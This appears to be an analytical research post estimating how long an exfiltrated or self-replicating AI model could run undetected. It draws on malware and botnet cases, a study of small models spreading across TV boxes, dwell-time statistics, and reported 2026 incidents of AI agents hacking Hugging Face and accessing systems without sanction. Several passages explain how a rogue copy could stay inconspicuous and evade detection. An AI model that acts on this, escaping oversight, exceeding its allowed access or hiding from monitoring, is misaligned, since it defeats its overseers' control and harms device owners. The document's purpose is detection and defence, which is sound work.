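In June 2021 the antivirus company Avast described Crackonosh, cryptocurrency-mining malware that criminals had hidden in pirated copies of games. It had been spreading since at least June 2018 and had infected more than 222,000 computers. Its operators had earned over $2 million, or about $9 per computer. Avast began investigating after users, who had not noticed the mining, complained online that their antivirus software had disappeared.

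The other case was much shorter, at roughly two weeks. In April 2013, a video game league called ESEA distributed an anti-cheating program containing a hidden Bitcoin miner that an employee had added. The miner ran on about 14,000 members' computers. Members noticed that their graphics cards were working hard when they weren't playing, and the league admitted what had happened.

The difference makes sense because Crackonosh ran on the ordinary processor, where heavy use can pass for a slow computer. ESEA's miner used the graphics card, and competitive players pay attention to how their cards perform. But these are only two cases, and each figure covers a whole campaign rather than a single infection. Crackonosh had been spreading for three years when Avast published its findings, but a computer that picked it up in May 2021 had been infected for only a month.

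A model would be at least as conspicuous as ESEA's miner, because it would use so much graphics memory that demanding games would stutter or fail to start. A high-end card can draw 450 watts at full load, or 324 kilowatt-hours over 30 days. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would add about $49 to the electricity bill, which many households would notice. The best hosts would be computers with good graphics cards that nobody uses for games any more.

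| Case | Machines | How long it ran | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 911 S5 | Millions of home computers | 2014 to July 2022, then an attempt to rebuild it | Investigation of a credit card fraud |
| BADBOX 2.0 | Over 10 million devices, by Google's count | Within 17 months of its predecessor's exposure | Fake advertising traffic |
| Anyproxy and 5socks | About 1,000 active routers a week | Since 2004, by its own advertising | – |
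| Crackonosh | 222,000 computers | At least 3 years | Missing antivirus software |
| ESEA's miner | 14,000 gaming computers | About 2 weeks | Owners who saw their graphics cards working |

### Fifteen TV boxes and a language model

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small AI models might be able to spread by themselves within months through home devices such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes. They tested parts of the process separately and did not release anything onto other people's devices.

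The researchers first tested whether a small model could get inference working on hardware it hadn't seen before. A 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on 8 of 9 types, though according to the Chinese article, it was installing a different model of similar size, not itself. Ordinary malware usually fails on systems its author didn't plan for, so this flexibility is the main advantage a model would add to a botnet.

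Models also succeeded at this task more often when they could read notes left by earlier attempts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the first generation succeeded 45% of the time and the best later generation 84%. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, reportedly made no difference. If that holds more widely, a small replicator would have little reason to contact a commercial model, so no developer would see requests from it.

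In another experiment, the researchers bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them. Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 13 gigabytes, too much for a single box with 4 gigabytes of memory. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second.

At that speed, 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) take about 43 minutes, and the boxes could write about 34,000 tokens in a day. A task that needed 100,000 tokens of reasoning and commands would take three days, plus the time to read error messages and other input.

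| Hardware | Model size | Tokens per second | Time for 1,000 tokens | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 TV boxes, from Zhou and Freeman | 26 billion parameters | 0.39 | 43 minutes | 34,000 |
| Virtualisation server without a GPU, estimated earlier | 27 billion parameters | About 7 | A little over 2 minutes | 640,000 |
| Small household computer, from Saxton | 1 billion parameters | About 13 | 77 seconds | 1.1 million |

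The bottom row comes from *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026), which tested a much smaller model on a single cheap board with 4 gigabytes of memory. The board kept doing its normal job and didn't overheat, so someone who hadn't installed the model might never have noticed it. But the model made the basic mistake of trying to switch on a garage light that didn't exist, even though it had a list of the three devices it was allowed to control and an instruction to refuse anything else. Saxton also had a model four times the size ready, but didn't run it because it would have left too little memory for the board's own work.

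A model that fits easily on one device is therefore fast and inconspicuous but unreliable. A more capable model has to be spread over several devices, which makes it slow and fragile. If each of 15 boxes is switched on 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are on together only 46% of the time. A replicator could keep spare copies of each part, but it would then need more boxes. The researchers' boxes also shared one local network. Few homes have 15 TV boxes, so a real group would have to communicate over the internet.

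Even a very large botnet would have modest computing power by the standards of AI companies. Two million devices, about as many as Kimwolf had, would make 133,000 groups of 15. If each group produced 0.39 tokens per second, together they would produce 52,000. The Chinese article gives 80,000, which it equates with 40 H100 GPUs. By the same conversion, 52,000 equals about 26 H100s. The thief who misused METR's AI credits spent enough to rent more than ten times as many.

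A stolen copy of a leading closed model would be too large to run on these devices. Nolan writes that some of these models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, 5 trillion parameters would take up 2.5 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 600 TV boxes. The study is mainly about small open-weight models. An exfiltrated frontier model could make better use of home devices by relaying its traffic through them, as 911 S5's customers did.

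### Copying from one device to the next

The researchers tested the whole copying process in a firewalled network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. A model had to find the other machines, copy the files across and start a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the process. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

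The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists two limitations that the researchers acknowledged. The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so the result is an upper bound on what would happen in the real world. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server, because the devices were too small for it, and installed a smaller model on them instead of copying itself. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

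If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, and a replicator that carries its own weights might become possible soon afterwards. The researchers call the date a rough estimate and say that nobody yet has "a full rogue replicator".

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, thought the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. Nolan quotes him as saying that the study was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the researchers had left the target machines open.

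The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for when models become capable enough.

Kurtzer is right about the set-up, and Zhou and Freeman had disclosed the open port and the separate server. But his objections don't all weaken the warning equally. The instruction to spread matters if the question is whether a model would start replicating on its own, but much less if a criminal might give the same instruction. On the open port, other experiments this year have had models break into vulnerable servers before copying weights to them, and BADBOX 2.0 shows how many insecure devices are already in people's homes.

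A more serious weakness is where the directing model runs. The study combines a capable model that is too large for the devices with small models that fit on them but can't yet do the job. Until a capable enough model fits on the devices, a network of this kind has a central point, much like the servers police seized from 911 S5. The researchers' claim that a replicator would be hard to shut down depends on removing that point.

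### How fast would it spread, and who would see it?

Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. If the number doubled every three days, one infected device would become two million in about 63 days. Half of those devices would have been infected in the last three days, so the typical infection would be recent even though the oldest had gone unnoticed for two months.

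Even this rate looks demanding given the measured speed of the TV boxes. A group of 15 boxes could write only about 101,000 tokens in three days. To double in that time, it would have to take over 15 more boxes, using about 6,700 tokens on each. An agent could easily use more than that to work out an unfamiliar system, though it would need fewer once it had found a method that worked on many identical boxes.

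华尔街见闻 reports that the researchers see large data transfers as one way to notice the spread, since even a heavily compressed model of this kind takes up several gigabytes. An internet provider could look for TV boxes that suddenly upload that much data. Downloads alone would be a poor signal, because streaming a 4K film can use 7 gigabytes an hour, while an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up only 4 gigabytes. A 4-gigabyte upload from a TV box is much more unusual, but there would be no such upload if each device downloaded the weights from a public website.

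According to HUMAN Security, the FBI has given owners similar advice about BADBOX 2.0, telling them to watch for unexplained spikes in network traffic. But few people know how much data their television normally uses. Internet providers can see such changes more easily, although they would still have to persuade the owner to act on them.

Defenders could stop the spread without finding every infected device. As with an infectious disease, the outbreak dies out if each infected device infects, on average, fewer than one other before someone cleans it. For example, if a thousand infected devices each infect an average of 0.8 others, and the spread continues at that rate, the total will reach about 5,000 infections, including the first thousand.

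It would be difficult for owners to clean devices quickly enough to stop the software from spreading. If the number of infected devices doubles every three days and almost nobody is removing the software, each device infects another about every 4.3 days on average. To reduce the number of infected devices by cleaning alone, owners would have to remove the software in less than 4.3 days on average. Some of 911 S5's backdoors may have stayed in place for at least 22 months after the service ended.

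It would probably be easier to make devices harder to infect. Britain, for example, has banned manufacturers from selling smart devices with weak default passwords. If five in six of the devices that a replicator could otherwise enter were secure, it would take about six times as long to find each new host, and owners would have 26 days to clean a device instead of 4.3. Millions of older boxes would stay vulnerable until their owners threw them away. Zhou and Freeman want people to secure their systems but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay" (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026).

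## What time windows do the figures imply?

A rogue instance as hard to detect as the spies in Mandiant's cases would have about a 60% chance of going unnoticed for 90 days. If it were only as hard to detect as a typical intruder in those cases, the chance would be about 1%. Both estimates are calculated from median dwell times, which were 122 days for the spies and 14 days for intruders overall. Evidence on cloud accounts, neglected servers and home devices suggests other windows, from a few days to several years. All of these estimates depend on data with large gaps.

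### What the published medians leave out

An intrusion that nobody discovers has no recorded dwell time, so no median includes it. If investigators discover 100 intrusions with a median of 14 days, and another 25 are never discovered, the median for all 125 is the time by which 63 of the 100 had been discovered, probably about 20 days. If there were as many undiscovered intrusions as discovered ones, the median would be at least as long as the longest case on record.

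Nobody knows how many intrusions stay hidden, and the same is true of exfiltrated models. After the attack on Hugging Face, an essay titled *…but have the weights left the server?* argued that OpenAI should have to show that no copy of its model was running on someone else's computer. The essay called such a copy unlikely, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that there was one. Dwell-time figures can't help settle whether there was, because they would be the same with or without a hidden copy.

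Mandiant's figures for 2025 also omit intrusions that began that year and are still hidden. They cover the investigations it carried out in 2025, so they include some intrusions that began earlier. These two effects cancel out if the number of new intrusions is the same every year. If the number is growing, the reported median is too short, because the long intrusions discovered today began when there were fewer new intrusions. For example, if espionage intrusions doubled every year, a true median of 122 days would appear as about 91, and one of 14 days would appear almost unchanged.

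This distortion would be greatest for a new phenomenon. If the first rogue instances had started running six months ago, every one discovered so far would have been found within six months, even if most instances were to run undetected for years. The first public cases would therefore probably make detection look quicker than it is.

Unknown start dates also tend to shorten the published figures. The effect is small for a median of 14 days but could be large for espionage cases. If every espionage case older than the usual 90 days of logs were left out, a true median of 122 days would appear as about 39. Mandiant reports 122, so its investigators must often find older evidence elsewhere.

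The published median leaves out organisations that never hire an investigator, and this could bias it in either direction. Leaving out a company that deletes a cryptocurrency miner on the first day, and so doesn't need Mandiant, makes the median too long. Companies with no security staff may not discover an intruder for years, and excluding them makes it too short.

The published medians probably underestimate how long an intruder who stays silent would go undetected. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, 14% of intrusions came to light because the attackers announced them, which a rogue instance would have little reason to do.

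### If the chance of detection never changed

The simplest way to turn a median into a time window is to assume that a hidden intrusion has the same chance of being detected every day. Half of the intrusions then remain hidden after one median, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. If the median is *m* days, the chance that an intrusion is still hidden after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/*m*).

An exfiltrated model would have a 1.2% chance of running undetected for 90 days if the median time to detection were 14 days, and a 60% chance if the median were 122 days. These figures assume a constant daily chance of detection, which is 4.8% for the shorter median and 0.6% for the longer one.

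Nobody knows which median would fit a rogue instance better, so one approach is to treat the two as equally likely to be right and average the results.

| Days since the start | Still hidden, median of 14 days | Still hidden, median of 122 days | Still hidden, even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | 96% | 83% |
| 30 | 23% | 84% | 53% |
| 90 | 1% | 60% | 31% |
| 180 | Under 0.1% | 36% | 18% |
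| 365 | Under 0.1% | 13% | 6% |

The mixture has a median of about 35 days, but its mean is 98 days because some intrusions last much longer. About 98% of the intrusions still hidden after 90 days are the slow kind, so a copy that had stayed hidden that long would probably stay hidden for about another four months.

The even split is a guess, and the median depends on it. It would be 20 days if only a quarter of rogue instances were as hard to detect as spies, and 74 days if three quarters were.

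Data from Sophos allow a small check on this way of mixing cases. According to Sophos (2026), 69% of its latest cases came from customers it monitors constantly and 31% from firms that called for help. The two groups had medians of two and five days, and mixing their cases in those proportions gives a combined median of 2.6 days. Sophos reports whole days, so this agrees with its published median of three.

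A constant detection rate fits mixed groups of intruders poorly because conspicuous intruders get caught early. Mandiant's overall median time to detection for 2024 was 11 days, so at a constant rate 36% of intrusions would be detected in the first week. The actual share was 45.1%, according to Cybernexum. A constant-rate calculation based only on the overall median will therefore understate how many intrusions last for months.

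Some detection methods also follow a schedule. An owner who checks every monthly invoice will notice a hijacked cloud account within 30 days, with a median of 15 days. If the chance of detection were instead the same every day, with the same median, a quarter of hijackings would still be undetected after 30 days.

The calculation also covers only the chance that nobody has noticed a copy. An undetected copy might still stop running if it crashed, ran out of money or was lost when the owner replaced the machine.

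### Ten copies and one discovery

A model that has spread to several machines gives more people a chance to notice it. If *N* copies have the same median time to detection, *m*, and are detected independently, the median time until the first detection is *m*/*N*. For ten copies, each as hard to detect as a spy, that is about 12 days.

But the remaining nine may last much longer. If each discovery results in only that copy being removed, the median time until someone finds the last of the ten is about 476 days. On day 30, there is an 82% chance that someone has found at least one copy, yet on average more than eight of the ten are still hidden.

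Finding one copy may not reveal the others, because the person who finds it may not recognize what it is. A server owner who mistakes a copy for a cryptocurrency miner and wipes the server destroys evidence that could have led to the others. Even an owner who investigates may find no record of the other machines. As far as public accounts show, Hugging Face's discovery in July did not reveal everything the same agents had done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI later said credentials on four other platforms had also been compromised.

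Suppose that one discovery in ten leads to recognition, a proportion chosen only for illustration. If there are ten copies and nobody replaces those that are lost, there is a 35% chance that their owners will remove all of them without anyone learning what they were. If lost copies are always replaced, the median time to recognition is 122 days, the same as the median time to detect a single copy.

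Copies of the same model would not be fully independent, because they might make the same mistakes and one security company might protect several of their hosts. If one alarm exposed all ten, the first detection would come no sooner than for a single copy, but no copies would remain undetected. The median time to first detection should therefore lie between *m*/*N* and *m*. A defender can also learn more from finding one copy when the copies are more alike.

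### Windows for three kinds of machine

A model could run on cloud GPUs, on a server that nobody monitors or on devices in people's homes. Each window below is a judgement about where the median time undetected is likely to fall, so individual cases could be much shorter or longer. The table has separate rows for cloud GPUs on hijacked accounts and cloud GPUs that the model or its operators pay for.

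| Where the model runs | Time to detection | Time to recognition | Main figures behind the row | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked cloud GPUs | 3 days to 1 month | 10 days to several months, or never | METR's three weeks; monthly bills; the 3 to 5 days of the spending-alert example | Low |
| Paid-for cloud GPUs | 1 month to over a year | Later than detection, or never | 122 days for North Korean IT workers | Very low |
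| Unmonitored servers | 4 to 13 months | 4 months to several years, or never | 122 days for spies; 393 days for BRICKSTORM | Low |
| Home computers and smart devices | 2 weeks to 3 years | Months to years, or never | About two weeks for ESEA's miner; at least three years for Crackonosh | Very low |

A low grade means that someone has measured how long unauthorised activity lasted in a similar setting, but not for a rogue model. A very low grade means that the figure comes from a different setting or from the age of a whole criminal campaign. No row has a higher grade because nobody has measured how long a rogue model runs undetected. The grades apply to the detection times, and confidence in the recognition times is very low in every row.

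The window for hijacked cloud GPUs is the narrowest because unauthorised use costs someone money. That window could still be wrong for an account with no bill to check, like METR's.

The true window for unmonitored servers could be shorter, because a model would put far more load on a machine than the intruders in the published cases did. It could also be longer, as at SK Telecom, where intruders went undetected for 1,352 days.

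The window for home devices runs from two weeks to three years because the evidence doesn't support a narrower range. Both limits come from the lengths of whole campaigns, so many of the individual infections were presumably shorter.

The recognition times start from the Hugging Face case, in which about a week passed between detection and recognition. Adding a week to the shortest cloud detection time gives 10 days. Recognition would probably take longer without a developer's records to search, and an owner who deletes the unfamiliar software may never recognise the model.

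### A test against the incidents of 2026

Hugging Face noticed its intruders in about two days. The chance of detection that soon would be 50% with a median of two days, as for Sophos's monitored customers, about 9% with a median of 14 days, and about 1% with a median of 122 days. The case therefore fits a closely monitored company much better than a neglected server, as expected. It is weak evidence about the table, which covers owners of machines that run a model, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran their inference elsewhere.

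How well OpenAI's lag fits a 14-day median depends on when the count starts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the main part of the attack from 8 July, which makes the lag 12 days. With a 14-day median, 55% of intrusions would last at least that long. Counting from the first unsanctioned internet access in May makes the lag 55 days, and only 7% of intrusions would last that long.

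The oldest incident at Anthropic went unnoticed for 182 to 242 days. If intrusions were detected at a constant rate, with a median of 14 days, a lag that long would be almost impossible. With a median of 122 days, between a quarter and about a third of intrusions would last that long. But the agent had stopped long before anyone noticed, so neither median really applies.

According to *The rise of rogue AI agents*, a blog post by the security vendor CultureAI, Anthropic found its first three cases soon after OpenAI's disclosure, and Meta reported an incident of its own a few days after Anthropic's announcement. If the daily chance of detection were constant, discoveries would be spread out over the year. This cluster suggests instead that detection was unlikely until something made people look, and then became quick.

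SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that other organisations could not begin searching for OpenAI's agents until OpenAI's public disclosure, five days after Hugging Face's.

No single median fits both two days and more than six months. A mixture of distributions can, but almost any broad mixture would fit, because there are only a few incidents and several were discovered because of one another. The incidents are better evidence for wide estimates than for any particular number.

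### Expert estimates and fictional forecasts

Nobody seems to have published an expert estimate of how long a rogue instance would run undetected on the open internet. The closest research is on whether outsiders could detect one at all. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in AI, cybersecurity and open-source investigation. They concluded that public information could help reveal an AI system outside human control, but could not do so in real time or with high confidence by itself. They could not check their methods against real cases because nobody had confirmed any.

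Bollinger and colleagues expect outsiders to see less as a model moves from cloud services to local machines. This supports the longer windows for unmonitored servers and home devices. They also observe that the cloud companies and others who can see the traces are mostly not the people watching for AI risks, which is a reason to expect that someone will detect the traces before anyone recognizes that they come from an exfiltrated model.

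The most promising signal they identify is traffic to the companies that run inference for others, since most capable agents have to send their requests there. They recommend watching for this traffic, which would help find an agent that depends on a hosted model. It would often miss a rogue instance, because a copy running its own weights on a hijacked server would send no such requests, although the cloud company could still see the server. They rate the feasibility of detecting replication across computers as low without regulatory access to private data, and high with it.

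In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI agents could not yet operate autonomously for long enough to cause a loss of control, and that researchers had shown persistence only in laboratories. If so, a rogue copy would probably have failed before anyone needed to find it. Later results have weakened this argument. In May, models broke into servers and installed working copies of other models, and in July OpenAI's agents kept an attack going for days.

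The closest published forecast estimates the number of rogue AIs but not how long they go undetected. *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, has about 100,000 rogue instances running by November 2026. If their median time to detection were 122 days, people would detect about 570 of them every day. Even if only one detection in 1,000 led someone to recognise a rogue model, that would happen about every two days. No such case is public, so a population of that size would be hard to reconcile with the record.

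A much smaller population would be easy to miss. If five copies had been running for 60 days, with the same median and one in ten detections leading to recognition, there would be an 86% chance that nobody yet knew about them. The lack of public cases is therefore good evidence against a large population of rogue models and weak evidence against a few.

The scenario also includes a cloud company that notices suspicious customers and works out they are probably a capable AI. The company or one of its employees copies the weights and sells access to them instead of telling the authorities. This is fiction, but it illustrates a real difficulty with recognition times, since the first person to recognise a model may have a reason to keep quiet.

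In other stories, the answer is an assumption. *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, by the same author, compares four fictional accounts of AIs on the loose. In two, the escape goes largely undetected. In another, the developer announces it, and in the last, fairly weak rogue AIs are common knowledge. The author says the comparison is not an attempt to judge which outcome is most plausible, so it can't serve as a forecast.

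### What would change the estimates most?

The estimates depend heavily on how much a model does and how likely anyone is to notice each action. If a copy does ten things a day that could expose it, and each has a 0.5% chance of being noticed, the median time to detection is about 14 days. With only one such action a day, it is 138 days. The two published medians could therefore differ because some intruders were much more active than others, even if the defenders were equally attentive.

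Defenders can't know in advance how active a model will be, but they can improve their chance of noticing what it does. If that chance doubles, the median time to detection halves at any level of activity. If nobody is monitoring a machine, the chance there is zero and even a very active model may go unnoticed on it, though the model's victims might still detect it.

The size of the model matters most where someone counts the GPUs or pays for them. In the earlier spending-alert example, a copy on 64 GPUs set off the larger company's alert, but a copy on two did not. The longest windows are also doubtful for large models, because most of the machines those figures come from could not run one.

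Whether anyone is looking for the copy probably matters more than its activity or size, and this can change suddenly. For example, a copy as hard to detect as a spy would have a 60% chance of staying hidden for 90 days. If the developer announced the theft on day 34 and the resulting search raised the detection rate to that of a typical intrusion, the chance would fall to about 5%. Nobody has measured how much such an announcement would help. This would depend on whether the developer published enough for others to recognise the model, and on whether the owners of neglected machines joined the search.

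A broader search can also produce more false alarms. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study how an organisation could catch malicious insiders with honeypots. Beyond a certain number, extra honeypots hardly raise the chance of catching an insider within a given period, but they still catch the insider sooner. In one comparison, six honeypots gave a 99% chance of catching the insider, and two gave the same chance over a period three times as long. The chance of false detection was 32% with six honeypots and 28% with two. Defenders looking for a rogue model would face a similar choice between speed and false alarms.

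Mandiant advises companies to stage realistic attacks on themselves and measure how long their security teams take to notice and respond. These drills could include the test suggested earlier, in which a company runs a model on one of its own servers without telling its security team. Results from many companies would be a much better basis for the server and cloud rows than cases of spies hiding on network equipment or a single stolen key.
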